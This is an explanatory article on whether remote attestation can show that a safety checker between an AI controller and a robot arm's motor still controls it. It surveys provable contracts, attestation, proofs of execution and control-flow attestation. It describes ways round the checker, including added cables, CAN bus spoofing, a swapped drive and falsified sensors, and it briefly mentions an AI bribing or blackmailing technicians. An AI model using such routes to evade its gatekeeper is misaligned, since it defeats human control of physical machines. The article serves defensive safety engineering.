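# Remote Attestation That a Safety Checker Still Controls a Device's Actuators

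## What is a safety checker in an actuation path, and who wants to verify it remotely?

A safety checker is a small trusted component that lets a command reach an actuator only if the command meets a stated rule. An actuator is the part of a machine that acts on the world, such as a motor, valve, heater or pump. Several proposals in AI safety put such a checker between an AI system and a physical device. The reasoning is that even if people never fully understand a powerful AI, they can still limit what its outputs do to the world. Remote attestation is an older technique from computer security, in which a device sends signed evidence about its hardware and software to a distant party, the verifier. Combining the two could let a regulator query a robot over a network and learn whether its checker is still in place. The difficulty is that the evidence comes from a chip and doesn't show whether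 the motor is still wired to it.

### One joint of a robot arm

In an industrial robot arm, for example, an AI controller (a computer running a learned model) uses camera images and joint angles to calculate many times a second how fast the elbow should turn. It sends each speed request to the checker, a separate small computer with a short program. If the request passes, the checker forwards it to the drive, the power electronics that control the motor's current. The drive follows the command by feeding the motor energy from a power supply in timed pulses.

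| Connection | What travels along it | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller to checker | Requested motion, with a proof or signature if the rule needs one | Network cable |
| Checker to drive | Approved commands | A machine-control bus such as CAN or EtherCAT |
| Power supply to drive | Energy for the motion | Heavy direct-current cable |
| Drive to motor | Current for the windings | Three thick conductors |
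| Motor back to drive, checker and controller | Shaft angle | Sensor cable, then the bus |

The actuation path is everything that commands and power pass through between the controller and the motor. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a robot into four layers. The bottom layer contains the sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level communication, and they describe it as the last line of defence against physical harm. The second layer contains the operating system, drivers and buses, the third contains perception, planning and the AI models, and the top layer contains cloud services, including over-the-air software updates. The AI controller belongs to the third layer. The checker works lower down, close to where software passes commands to the bus. A real arm has several joints, and one checker might serve them all,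 but a single joint is enough to show the problem.

### How a command gets approved

A safety checker might enforce the rule that an elbow joint must never bend past 90 degrees. In this example, the joint is at 80 degrees, the controller requests a speed of 30 degrees per second for the next hundredth of a second, and the brake can slow the joint by at least 60 degrees per second every second. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes an angle of *v*²/2*a*, which here is 900/120, or 7.5 degrees. The joint also travels 0.3 degrees during the step, so it could still stop at 87.8 degrees, and the checker allows the command. A request for 40 degrees per second would need 13.7 degrees, but only 10 remain, so the checker blocks it or substitutes a slower speed (34 would just fit).

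The checker can do arithmetic this simple without the AI's help. Proofs are useful when the rule covers something harder, such as the path of the whole arm around a moving person over the next ten seconds. The controller then has to find a proof that its plan obeys the rule and attach it to the command, and the checker only has to go through the proof line by line. Much of the argument in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) depends on this difference in effort. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet a 300-line program can check any proof in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's size. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. The AI may write the proof, however long and unreadable, but it may not write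 the short proof-checker, which is the part people have to understand.

Signatures are the simpler alternative. Someone with authority approves a command in advance and signs it with a secret key, and the checker verifies the signature with the matching public key. This suits a machine that does separate, nameable jobs better than an elbow joint that receives a hundred new commands every second.

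*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which the authority signs rules instead of individual commands. In the main example, a car, a "rule enforcement module" sits between the AI and the steering, motors and brakes, and accepts only rules with a valid signature. Its logic is deterministic and excludes recursion, so that engineers can test all of it or prove it correct. The module computes rectify(*c*, *r*, *s*), which takes a command *c*, a rule *r* and the current state *s* and returns a command that the rule allows, possibly "do nothing". The paper assumes that people can write a rule that makes the result acceptable for every *c* in every *s*, and if so, every command that leaves the module is acceptable. This guarantee doesn't cover commands that reach the steering by another route, so the operating system gives only the module access to the actuator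 ports.

### Provable contracts and guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, head of Beneficial AI Research, supplied much of the vocabulary for this idea. A *provable contract* uses secure hardware to check an action against a formal specification before the action happens. *Provably compliant hardware* is hardware that operates under such a contract. They name drones, robots, graphics processors, manufacturing centres and DNA synthesizers as candidates. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the virus by drone. If provable contracts governed all of this hardware, the processors would not run the uncertified design program, the synthesizer would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off.

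Tegmark and Omohundro write that under a provable contract, "it is provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract". This is best read as the standard a device would have to meet for its contract to count as provable. It would be far too strong as a description of hardware that anyone can buy. Tegmark and Omohundro list two relevant problems as still unsolved: creating a formal framework for compliant hardware, covering everything from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers, and creating formal models of tamper detection.

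Omohundro has since worked out how the idea would apply to synthesizers. Machines with no restrictions on what they make cost a few thousand dollars. Under the proposal, a governing body or a committee overseeing the research would sign the sequences it judged safe, and the machine would make only signed sequences. Hardware resembling Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected section of the chips in its phones, would check the signatures and erase its own keys if it detected tampering. Omohundro also requires the secure hardware to be part of the machine's core operation, which probably matters more than the cryptography. A signature reader added to the front of a synthesizer achieves little if the pumps and valves behind it still accept commands from a laptop.

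In 2024 a larger group that included both men published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that gives the general frame. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, summarises its three parts. A *world model* describes what would happen as a result of a given output from the AI. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the output against the specification, relative to the model. (Remote attestation uses the word verifier for the distant party that judges a device's evidence, and below it always has that meaning. The component in the arm is the checker.)

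The elbow has all three. The 90-degree limit is the specification, and the stopping formula and the claim about the brake are the world model. The model can be inexact if it errs on the safe side, so the claim is "at least 60". If the brake wears and provides only 40, the elbow can overshoot even though the arithmetic is still right. The defence of the approach therefore adds a monitor that compares the machine's behaviour with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious backup controller when they diverge.

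The elbow's world model also assumes that the motor turns only when the drive receives a command from the checker. This assumption is easy to leave unwritten. If somebody runs a second cable to the drive, the elbow can go past 90 degrees even though every proof remains valid.

Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* (2025) describes the provable contract as a gatekeeper between an AI and the software, hardware or networks it acts on. The contract executes an action if and only if the accompanying proof is valid. The essay states that the hardware checking the proof must itself be secure.

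Public funding has moved away from gatekeepers on physical machines. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, partly to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifiable gatekeepers. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus had become less likely. The programme had moved £18m from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and had chosen cybersecurity as its first field of application. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a £59m programme with eight new cybersecurity projects worth £22m. ARIA dropped a planned second call for work on cyber-physical systems (machinery controlled by software), though the first round of projects continues.

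ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might stay out of public hands. For robot arms, the same reasoning arguably supports the opposite conclusion, because if anyone can run a capable AI, a regulator can't count on the AI's maker to restrain it, and the device becomes one of the few places left to put a limit. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues still recommended hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during execution.

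### Why one inspection is not enough

Even on the day an inspector visits the factory, traces every cable in the arm, confirms the checker's software and signs a certificate, there is still a question of whether this is the machine the safety proof describes. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, has asked how anyone can know that the two match, down to the transistors and wires. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his question and answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system. It also concedes that real confidence requires trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Ammann treats the matter as unfinished work: a regulator reading a vendor's safety case needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to this particular system.

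Remote verification gets harder as the arm and its use change over time. A technician replaces a burnt-out drive with a different model, which has a service port that the old one lacked. The manufacturer sends the checker a software update. The factory moves the arm to a cell where people work, so the rule has to change. Later, the owner sells the arm to a firm that no inspector has ever visited. Tegmark and Omohundro propose governing rule changes with "meta-contracts", formal conditions on how anyone may alter a contract, and Wang and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from a minimum number of authorised people. Neither measure covers hardware changes such as the new drive.

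These events are ordinary and mostly legitimate, but any of them could leave a bypass, a change that lets the motor move without the checker's approval. Banning repairs is hardly realistic, and a visit after each one would be expensive for an owner with a few arms and infeasible for a regulator with tens of thousands. Evidence that the device can send by itself, as often as the verifier likes, would fill the gap between visits, provided it covers the right things.

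### Operators and regulators

How strong the evidence must be depends on who is asking for it. An operator with two hundred robot arms in its own factories wants an accurate answer because it pays for the accidents. It can lock the cabinets, choose its technicians and send someone to look when a report seems odd. It worries about network intruders, careless repairs and the AI controller itself.

The design by Wang and colleagues fits this case fairly well. They assume the AI has unlimited intelligence and the worst intentions, but can attack only through software and networks. They exclude physical attacks, such as a robot soldering an actuator's control circuits to the AI's output port. That exclusion is reasonable for a car, but it deserves a second look in a factory full of robot arms, because some of them may have the tools for such an attack.

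A regulator deals with an owner who has the robot arm, a workshop and plenty of time. The owner may also have a motive to cheat, because the checker might slow production or block a job that a customer would pay for. Such an owner would do better to leave the checker alone, still powered, connected and reporting normally, and send the motor commands from somewhere else. Omohundro notes that devices in an adversary's possession, as the arm may be, are much harder to secure than critical hardware in large data centres, where guards and fences can keep adversaries away.

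The two cases can overlap. Omohundro also warns that an AI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail the people around it. If an operator's technician gives in, the operator faces the same problem as the regulator, but on its own premises.

Both kinds of verifier want to establish three facts remotely about the elbow joint. First, the checker is genuine, meaning it is the hardware and software that somebody reviewed. Second, it is running now, not just when it produced an earlier report. Third, it has exclusive control of the motor, meaning the drive accepts commands only from the checker and no other source of current reaches the windings. A chip can hold evidence about its own identity and software, but exclusive control depends on the cables, the drive and the power supply, which are outside the chip.

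## What does a remote attestation report prove about a chip?

Remote attestation can show that the elbow's checker is genuine and, within limits, that it is running now. The usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as guidance, not a binding standard. *RFC 9334* names the parties to an exchange and the messages that pass between them, but leaves the cryptography and message formats to each implementer.

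### One exchange with the elbow's checker

The exchange starts when the arm powers up, before the regulator sends anything. The checker first runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. That program computes a hash of the bootloader, the code that runs next. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one bit of the data gives a different hash. The bootloader then hashes the checker's main program and its rule file, which contains the 90-degree limit, before starting the program. In this process, called measured boot, each layer stores the hash of the next where later layers can't alter it. Altered software can still start, but its recorded hash won't match the expected one.

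Some time later the regulator's server sends a nonce, a fresh random number. A protected part of the checker joins the nonce to the stored hashes and signs everything with the attestation key *k*, a secret key inside the chip:

report = Sign*ₖ*(bootloader hash ‖ program hash ‖ rule hash ‖ nonce)

The symbol ‖ means "joined to". The server checks the signature with the public key that matches *k*, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the answer arrived within a time limit. Then it compares each hash with a reference value, which is the hash of the reviewed version. If everything matches, the server issues a signed verdict that the checker has passed. If a technician had raised the elbow's limit to 120 degrees, the rule hash would not match its reference value and the checker would fail attestation, even with its program unchanged.

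| Role in RFC 9334 | Who plays it here | What the others trust it for |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The checker | Measuring its software correctly and keeping *k* secret |
| Endorser | The maker of the checker's chip | Vouching only for keys that are inside genuine chips |
| Reference value provider | The firm that wrote the checker's software | Supplying hashes of reviewed versions and no others |
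| Verifier | The regulator's server | Judging the evidence by the right policy |
| Relying party | The regulator's licensing office | Acting on the verdict, and keeping any factory details confidential |

The report's reliability depends mostly on the endorser, which is the chip maker. Nothing measures the read-only program or the circuit that stores *k*, so the server has to trust the maker's assurance about both, usually given as a certificate for the public key. If the maker's factory leaks keys, or certifies a key that an attacker chose, the attacker can forge passing reports.

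A maker's certificate may also cover a whole product line. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A regulator likewise needs to identify specific checkers. If its policy accepts any genuine checker, a pass shows only that some genuine checker answered. An inspector can make it possible to tell which one answered by recording the public key of the checker in each arm.

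Instead of an office, the relying party could be a watchdog timer that resets the machine when fresh passes stop arriving. For dangerous equipment such as power grids and chemical plants, the document describes a device next to the machinery. This device accepts commands only from a requester whose attestation satisfies its policy. In the arm, that device would be the drive.

### How old the measurement is

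The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the hashes may be older. Suppose the arm starts up in March, an intruder gets malicious code into the checker's working memory in May, and the regulator sends a nonce in June. The checker passes because the June signature covers hashes taken in March, before the intrusion. Birkholz and colleagues warn about this problem and leave it to the signer to ensure that old values are still valid.

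Phones have the same limitation. In *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times*, Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026) point out that Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity check an app only when it loads or shortly afterwards. They attribute this to the overhead of switching between isolated processes for each measurement. Their prototype puts the measuring code inside the app's own memory, protected by a new hardware permission in ARM processors. This cuts the overhead of frequent measurements by a factor of roughly 30 to 55 compared with using a separate process. The prototype still depends on a sound operating system.

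A small microcontroller can instead hash its whole program memory whenever the verifier requests a report. But between reports, malware could arrive, move the elbow and erase itself. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a fix called RATA. If program memory has changed since the last report, a small circuit saves the new nonce in a record that no software can edit. Otherwise the old nonce stays. The verifier logs when it sends each nonce, so the saved one dates the latest change. If the verifier has already checked the current program, the report only needs to cover the record. This takes about 50 milliseconds instead of a second on an 8 MHz chip with 8 kilobytes of program memory.

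### Proofs of execution

A program can be present and unchanged without ever running. Malware elsewhere in the checker's memory could leave the elbow rule intact, skip it, and send its own speeds to the drive. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) makes the general point that attestation certifies the installed software but guarantees nothing about what the device then computes. A *proof of execution* adds evidence that a given function ran from start to finish after the verifier's request and produced a given output.

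*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) presents a design, first posted as VAPE and later renamed APEX, that several later designs extend. The verifier sends a nonce and names two regions of memory, one for the code and one for its output. A circuit beside the processor watches the address of the current instruction, every write to memory, and every interrupt (a signal that makes the processor switch tasks). The circuit controls a single bit, EXEC, which no software can write.

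EXEC becomes 1 when the processor reaches the first instruction of the named code. It falls back to 0 if an interrupt arrives during the run, if the processor leaves before the last instruction, or if anything else changes the code, the output or the nonce before the chip has produced its proof. To get it back to 1, the code has to start again from the beginning. The chip then computes

*H* = HMAC(KDF(*K*, nonce), code, output, settings)

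where the settings include EXEC, the nonce and the boundaries of the two regions. HMAC is a keyed hash, and KDF derives a one-time key from the chip's secret *K* and the nonce. The verifier repeats the calculation with the code it expects, the output it received and EXEC set to 1, and accepts only if the results match. It therefore needs a copy of *K*, unlike with a signature, and anyone who steals the copy can forge proofs.

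The researchers used a model checker, a program that explores every state a circuit can reach, to verify 20 rules about the hardware in about three minutes. One rule is that an interrupt during the named code always clears EXEC. The design needs 2% more registers and 12% more look-up tables (a measure of the amount of logic) than the attestation hardware it is built on.

Time is the harder constraint. A proof covering 8 kilobytes takes around 900 milliseconds at 8 MHz, and the time is proportional to the amount of memory covered. The elbow receives a new command every 10 milliseconds, and a proof completed in that time could cover only about 90 bytes of code and output. A chip this slow could produce proofs for occasional test runs of the elbow rule, but not for every command.

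The ban on interrupts is also awkward for a machine that has to react to messages on its bus. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, remove it in a successor called PEARTS. It uses TrustZone-M, a feature of some commercial ARM microcontrollers that separates a secure part of the chip from the rest. Other tasks may interrupt the function, and while they run, the secure part blocks off the function's code, data and output ports. If another task touches one of these anyway, PEARTS records the event and lets the task continue. The chip then signs

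Sign*ₖ*(code hash ‖ nonce ‖ interference log ‖ timing log ‖ output)

The timing log matters for motors because even a correct speed command may be dangerous if it arrives 50 milliseconds late. The verifier receives both logs after the run, so PEARTS can expose interference with the elbow's output port but cannot prevent the movement.

The prototype ran beside an unmodified copy of FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for small devices, on a 110 MHz chip. Test programs took 10.6% to 19.8% longer with no competing tasks, and longer still as tasks were added. Setting up a proof took about 0.08 milliseconds and finishing it took at most 0.14, well within the elbow's 10-millisecond step. But the prototype signed proofs with a keyed hash, and a public-key signature would normally take longer. In November 2026, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* extended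 proofs of execution to machine-learning software on servers.

### Control-flow attestation

Suppose the AI controller sends the checker a malformed message that overflows a buffer and makes the processor jump past the comparison with 90 degrees. The reviewed code is unchanged and still runs to the end, but in the wrong order. A proof of execution can miss this because it relies on the code having no such bugs. *Control-flow attestation* adds a record of the path the processor took through the code.

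C-FLAT, the first such system (2016), inserts a call before each branch in the program. The call goes to a protected part of the chip, which adds the branch's destination to a running hash. One short hash represents the whole path, but in a long program the verifier can't recover the path from it, so most newer systems send the full log. OAT (2020) also checks some of the program's data. In their 2024 overview, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues note that OAT needs annotations from the programmer and fairly expensive trusted hardware.

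Malware that controls the device can still block the log from being sent. ACFA (2023) therefore uses dedicated hardware to interrupt the program when the log is full, send the log, and hold the program until the verifier responds. The elbow would miss ten commands during a typical internet round trip of 100 milliseconds.

*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) reduces the waiting with a design called CARAMEL. It splits the log in two and gives the protected hardware its own communication port, so one half can fill while the other is in transit. If both halves fill before an answer comes, the program still has to stop. The tests included a syringe pump and the motor control of a small tracked rover, with a 100-millisecond round trip. Compared with control-flow attestation that doesn't guarantee delivery, ACFA lengthened run times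 by 48.9% to 70.9%, and CARAMEL with a 4-kilobyte log by 15.5% to 22.6%. CARAMEL needs custom hardware, which adds 541 look-up tables and 283 registers to the chip. *RunPBA* (2025) avoids custom hardware by using features already in commercial processors.

A complete record of the program's path can still miss an attack. If an intruder changes the limit in working memory from 90 to 120, the processor makes the same comparison and takes the same branches as it would for a permitted movement. DIALED, another system in the 2024 overview, also logs every input so that the verifier can rerun the calculation. For the elbow, the verifier would start from 80 degrees and the requested speed, and find the discrepancy.

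A good checker may not need control-flow attestation. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argued in 2019 that the verifier can look for bugs, or prove their absence, before the code runs. This is realistic for a few hundred lines of checker code, but hard for an operating system. For the elbow, a proof of execution for formally verified code is probably the better choice. Control-flow attestation is more useful for larger, unverified software.

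### Signatures have to outlast the machine

An industrial arm can stay in service for well over a decade, and its reports can be trusted only while their signature algorithm remains secure. If somebody finds a way to calculate the private key *k* from the public key, they can forge a passing report for any checker that uses the algorithm, without physical access to an arm.

In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while they were testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so an arm's owner can't tell from the statement whether its checker is affected. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the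 public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards (algorithms designed to resist quantum computers). Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

A device with a long service life may need to change signature schemes more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no production system.

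Long-lived checkers therefore need replaceable algorithms. A common way to protect attestation code and keys from malware is to keep them in read-only memory, as APEX does, but then the owner can't upgrade them either. A replaceable design needs a secure way to install updates and a new endorsement for each new key. The owner also has to install the replacement before the old algorithm is broken, because after that an attacker can sign updates too.

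### From the chip to its pins

At most, a valid report shows that a chip holding key *k* ran code *h* and emitted output *o* on its pins at some time *t* between the verifier's request and the chip's answer. This conclusion assumes that nobody has extracted *k* and that the hardware works as designed. The papers on APEX, PEARTS and CARAMEL all exclude physical attacks, which a regulator has to expect from an owner with a workshop.

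The 2019 paper presents a fire sensor as an example of a device that "cannot lie". Its alarm function writes a 1 to the memory address that controls the buzzer's pin, waits two seconds and writes a 0. The proof shows that the function ran. If somebody cuts the wire to the buzzer, the function still runs and the chip produces an equally valid proof, but the buzzer doesn't sound.

The elbow's inputs have the same weakness, because the checker can prove that it used an angle of 80 degrees but not that the value came from the elbow's sensor. It can also prove that it approved a speed of 30 degrees per second and put that command on its pins. Giving the drive its own attesting chip would make the arm a composite device, in RFC 9334's terms, and add a similar statement about the drive, but the checker's report still wouldn't show where its pins lead.

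## Why does an intact checker not show that it controls the motor?

The checker does the job of a *reference monitor*. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed this mechanism so that people with different security clearances could share a US Air Force computer even if one of them was malicious. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, other programs or devices against a list of permitted uses. It must be tamperproof, invoked every time, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

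A safety checker is a reference monitor for a motor, so it must be tamper-proof, small enough to analyse, and always invoked. Attestation helps with the first two requirements, because matching hashes are evidence that nobody has altered the checker's program and that the chip holds the same short program reviewers analysed. Matching hashes don't show that every motor command goes through the checker, because that depends on the rest of the device.

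Anderson gave an example of a machine that had a working check but didn't always use it. On the Honeywell 635, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check switched off. Anderson's rule was that any program running without the check counts as part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamperproof and small. If a service laptop can command the elbow's drive directly, it must meet the same standard as the checker, which no ordinary laptop does.

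The reference monitor concept leaves out physical security and the protection of communication lines. Anderson expected existing measures to cover both, which was reasonable for a military computer centre. A regulator can't assume that such measures protect a robot arm in somebody else's factory.

### Exclusive control as a property of a graph

For the elbow, "always invoked" has a precise meaning if the arm is drawn as a graph, with a node for each part and an arrow wherever a command or energy can pass from one part to another:

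commands: AI controller → checker → drive

energy: power supply → drive → motor

The checker has *exclusive control* of the motor if every command to the drive must pass through the checker, all energy to the motor must pass through the drive, and the drive releases energy only on command. The motor's current doesn't flow through the checker, but the checker still governs it by controlling which commands reach the drive. In graph theory, a node *dominates* a target if every path from the source to the target passes through that node, so the checker must dominate the drive for commands and the drive must dominate the motor for energy.

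Now suppose somebody runs a cable from a laptop to the drive. This adds one arrow, laptop → drive, and the checker no longer has exclusive control, although all the old arrows are still there. The checker's next report contains the same bootloader, program and rule hashes as the last one, and only the nonce differs. None of these values depends on the cable, so any policy that passed the arm before will still pass it. Requesting reports more often doesn't help, and neither does a proof of execution, which covers only events inside the chip.

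Exclusive control is also hard to prove because it requires showing that no other connection to the drive or motor exists. The checker can confirm its own connection to the drive by sending a message and receiving an answer, but ruling out others requires someone to account for every terminal through which the drive could receive a command or the motor could receive current. A shared bus makes this harder because every other device on it could potentially command the drive through the same connector.

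### A second source of commands on the bus

CAN, a bus that might link the checker to the drive, is a pair of wires with no central controller. Any device can transmit when the bus is idle, and the others use or ignore each message based on its identifier. By convention, each identifier belongs to one sender, but basic CAN gives receivers no way to confirm who sent a message. If a second device sends a speed command with the checker's identifier, the drive follows it.

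Car thieves exploit this weakness. *The CAN Injection attack* (Tindell, 2023) describes the theft of a Toyota RAV4 from Ian Tabor, a car-security researcher. The car had an immobiliser, meant to stop the engine from starting without the owner's key, and its key unit exchanged sophisticated cryptographic messages with the key by radio. But the key unit's messages to the engine and doors had no cryptographic protection. The thieves left the radio link alone and imitated these messages with a device they attached to the bus through the wiring at a headlight.

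Tabor later bought one of these devices, and Tindell helped to analyse it. Sellers on the dark web offered versions for many makes of car. The device could also silence the other units on the bus, which defeats products that detect and interrupt forged messages. The key unit corresponds to the checker and the engine unit to the drive. If the key unit had supported attestation, it would presumably have passed during the theft, because its own hardware and software were intact. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) still describes bus injection through headlight assemblies as a method that thieves use.

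A newer bus may not solve the problem. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 papers on CAN security and concluded that most of CAN's weaknesses come from causes common to vehicle networks or to any medium in which all devices share one channel. Most of these causes, they found, carry over to three newer vehicle buses, CAN FD, CAN XL and 10BASE-T1S. They did not examine EtherCAT, the other bus that the arm might use. Tindell sees only two defenses against devices like the one used in the RAV4 theft. One is a gateway that separates a trusted part of the bus from the rest, but it fails if somebody can physically reach the trusted part. The other is to protect the messages cryptographically, which for the arm means a drive that authenticates every command.

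### Replaced parts and direct power

Changing the equipment connected to the cables can also bypass the checker, even if the cables themselves are untouched. Suppose a technician installs a new drive and enters the wrong gear ratio, so that the elbow turns twice as fast as the checker approves. At 80 degrees, the checker approves a speed of 30 degrees per second and calculates that the elbow will stop at 87.8 degrees. The elbow actually turns at 60 degrees per second. Since stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, the joint needs 30 degrees to stop instead of 7.5, and it ends up at 110.6 degrees even though the checker's program, rule file and arithmetic are all correct.

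An owner who wanted to cheat could go further and detach the original motor from the elbow, leave it turning freely, and move the joint with a second motor and drive. The checker would still have exclusive control of the original motor, but that motor would no longer move the joint.

Somebody could also keep the motor and connect a second drive to its windings. The motor turns when the right pattern of current flows through them, whatever the source. In the graph, the second drive adds an energy arrow that reaches the motor without going through the original drive. Authenticated commands don't prevent this, because the original drive isn't involved. The shaft sensor might register movement that the checker never approved, but the basic attestation report doesn't include the shaft angle.

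The checker has to control the brake that holds the arm as well as the drive, because if the brake releases, gravity can pull the elbow down even with no current in the windings.

### Force on the part that blocks movement

The Armatix iP1 was a .22-calibre "smart" pistol with an electronic lock. Fortune's *Smart Guns* (2015) reported that it was supposed to fire only within 10 inches of a special watch, which the owner activated for up to eight hours with a five-digit PIN. According to Forgotten Weapons' *Armatix iP1*, a metal block stopped the firing pin, and an electromagnet released the block when the watch authorised the gun. Without authorisation, the electromagnet received no current and pulling the trigger produced only a click. The lock was therefore fail-closed, meaning it prevented firing when approval or power was missing.

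In 2017 a hacker known as Plore used strong magnets to release the lock on an Armatix smart pistol. According to Hackaday's *Smart Gun Beaten by Dumb Magnets* (2017), the blocking part was made of ferrous metal, so a magnet could move it without interfering with the electronics. International Business Times' *Armatix smart gun hack* adds that the magnets were cheap and that Plore's only other equipment was a $20 piece of radio hardware for separate attacks on the gun's wireless link. As the pistol fired, an attestation chip inside it could still have reported accurately that the electronics were genuine and that nobody had authorised a shot.

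Robot arms contain similar parts. Many have a contactor (an electrically operated switch in the motor's power supply) and a brake that a spring holds closed until current releases it. In both, a small current moves a piece of metal, but another force can also move the metal or jam it, so a signed record of the current would not show the metal's position.

### False inputs to the checker

An intact checker can also approve unsafe commands if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the elbow's angle sensor has slipped and reads 20 degrees low, so it reads 65 degrees when the joint is at 85. The checker approves a request for 30 degrees per second, and the joint stops at 92.8 degrees, past its 90-degree limit. Later requests could take it almost to 110 degrees, where the sensor would read 90. The checker still technically has exclusive control, because every command went through it, but it approved those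 commands based on the wrong joint angle.

A slipped sensor has the same effect here as a sabotaged one. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in lidar, the laser ranging that many robots use to detect obstacles. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends validating a robot's estimate of its surroundings before applying safety rules to it, and treating feedback from each movement as untrusted until it is confirmed. For the elbow, a second angle sensor on the other side of the gearbox would catch an accidental slip, but an owner with a workshop could alter both sensors.

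### Designs that assume correct wiring

Researchers know about this gap but usually treat it as out of scope. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (Scopelliti, Pouyanrad et al., 2022) is unusually explicit about this. It describes a system that runs programs in enclaves, protected areas of a processor that other software can't alter. The system aims to guarantee that a program's source code and real sensor inputs together explain every physical output. In one example, a program turns off a field's water supply when moisture sensors detect flooding. If the water goes off, the operator should be able to conclude that the sensors detected excess water.

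Each sensor or actuator in this system has a *driver module*, a small protected program that operates it on behalf of the application. (It is software, unlike the drive in the arm.) The guarantee rests on four requirements for input and output:

| Requirement | Wording | Meaning for the elbow |
|---|---|---|
| IO1 | "the desired peripherals are connected to the right pins" | The checker's output pins really lead to the drive |
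| IO2 | The application's deployer can attest "exclusive access to the driver module", which in turn has exclusive access to its device | Only the elbow rule can use the driver module, and only the driver module can use the pins |
| IO3 | "only authenticated driver modules may take control of I/O devices" | After a restart, no other program can seize the pins first |
| IO4 | Output modules "do not produce outputs unless requested by the application module" | The driver module never sends speed commands of its own |

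The processor can enforce or report on IO2, IO3 and IO4, which concern software. IO1 must be assumed because, as Scopelliti and colleagues write, "misconfiguration in the physical world cannot be detected by remote attestation". They specify that driver modules control physical events only within the boundaries of the processor. "Exclusive access" to a device therefore means exclusive use of the memory addresses and pins that should lead to it.

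The infrastructure provider, which sets up the equipment, is responsible for IO1, and the design assumes that the provider is trustworthy. When a regulator checks a robot arm, the provider is the arm's owner, and the owner's honesty is one of the things the regulator wants to check.

In *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, Hasan and Mohan (2023) built SCATE, which is closer to the elbow's checker. It examines motor commands in the secure part of an ARM processor before ordinary software can send them out. They tested it on a rover, a flight controller, a robot arm and a syringe pump. Each switch into the secure part took about 66 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi running Linux. The rover had to issue four commands every 200 milliseconds, and checking them all would have taken 261 milliseconds. SCATE therefore checks a random selection, using game theory to set the probabilities so that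 an attacker can't predict which commands will go unchecked.

Such a checker fails Anderson's "always invoked" requirement even when the wiring is correct. If it picks two of the four commands to check, with equal probability, a single altered command has a 50% chance of getting through. This may be good enough for a rover that an attacker has to mislead repeatedly, because SCATE would soon detect the tampering. But the elbow could pass its limit after one bad command. If it starts at 80 degrees and moves at 40 degrees per second for a hundredth of a second, it reaches 93.7 degrees even if it brakes immediately afterwards. Faster hardware would remove this weakness. Hasan and Mohan measured a switching time of 2 milliseconds for a smaller ARM design without Linux, which would leave time to check each of the elbow's commands. Their attacker model would still exclude anyone who can physically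 control, switch off or damage the actuators, so it would not cover an attacker who adds a cable.

Wang and colleagues' rule enforcement module also depends on excluding physical attacks. Under that exclusion, an AI can bypass the module only by compromising the operating system, which integrity checks protect. The argument is valid under its assumptions, but it reduces the question of whether the module is always invoked to whether software has been tampered with.

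### Why a wire can't attest

RFC 9334 appears to offer a way to include the wiring in the attestation. It describes composite devices, such as a large network router in which each slot can produce its own evidence. One slot, the *lead attester*, collects the evidence from the others and adds evidence about the layout of the whole router. In the arm, the checker could be the lead attester, reporting that it has a drive attached and passing on the drive's own signed evidence.

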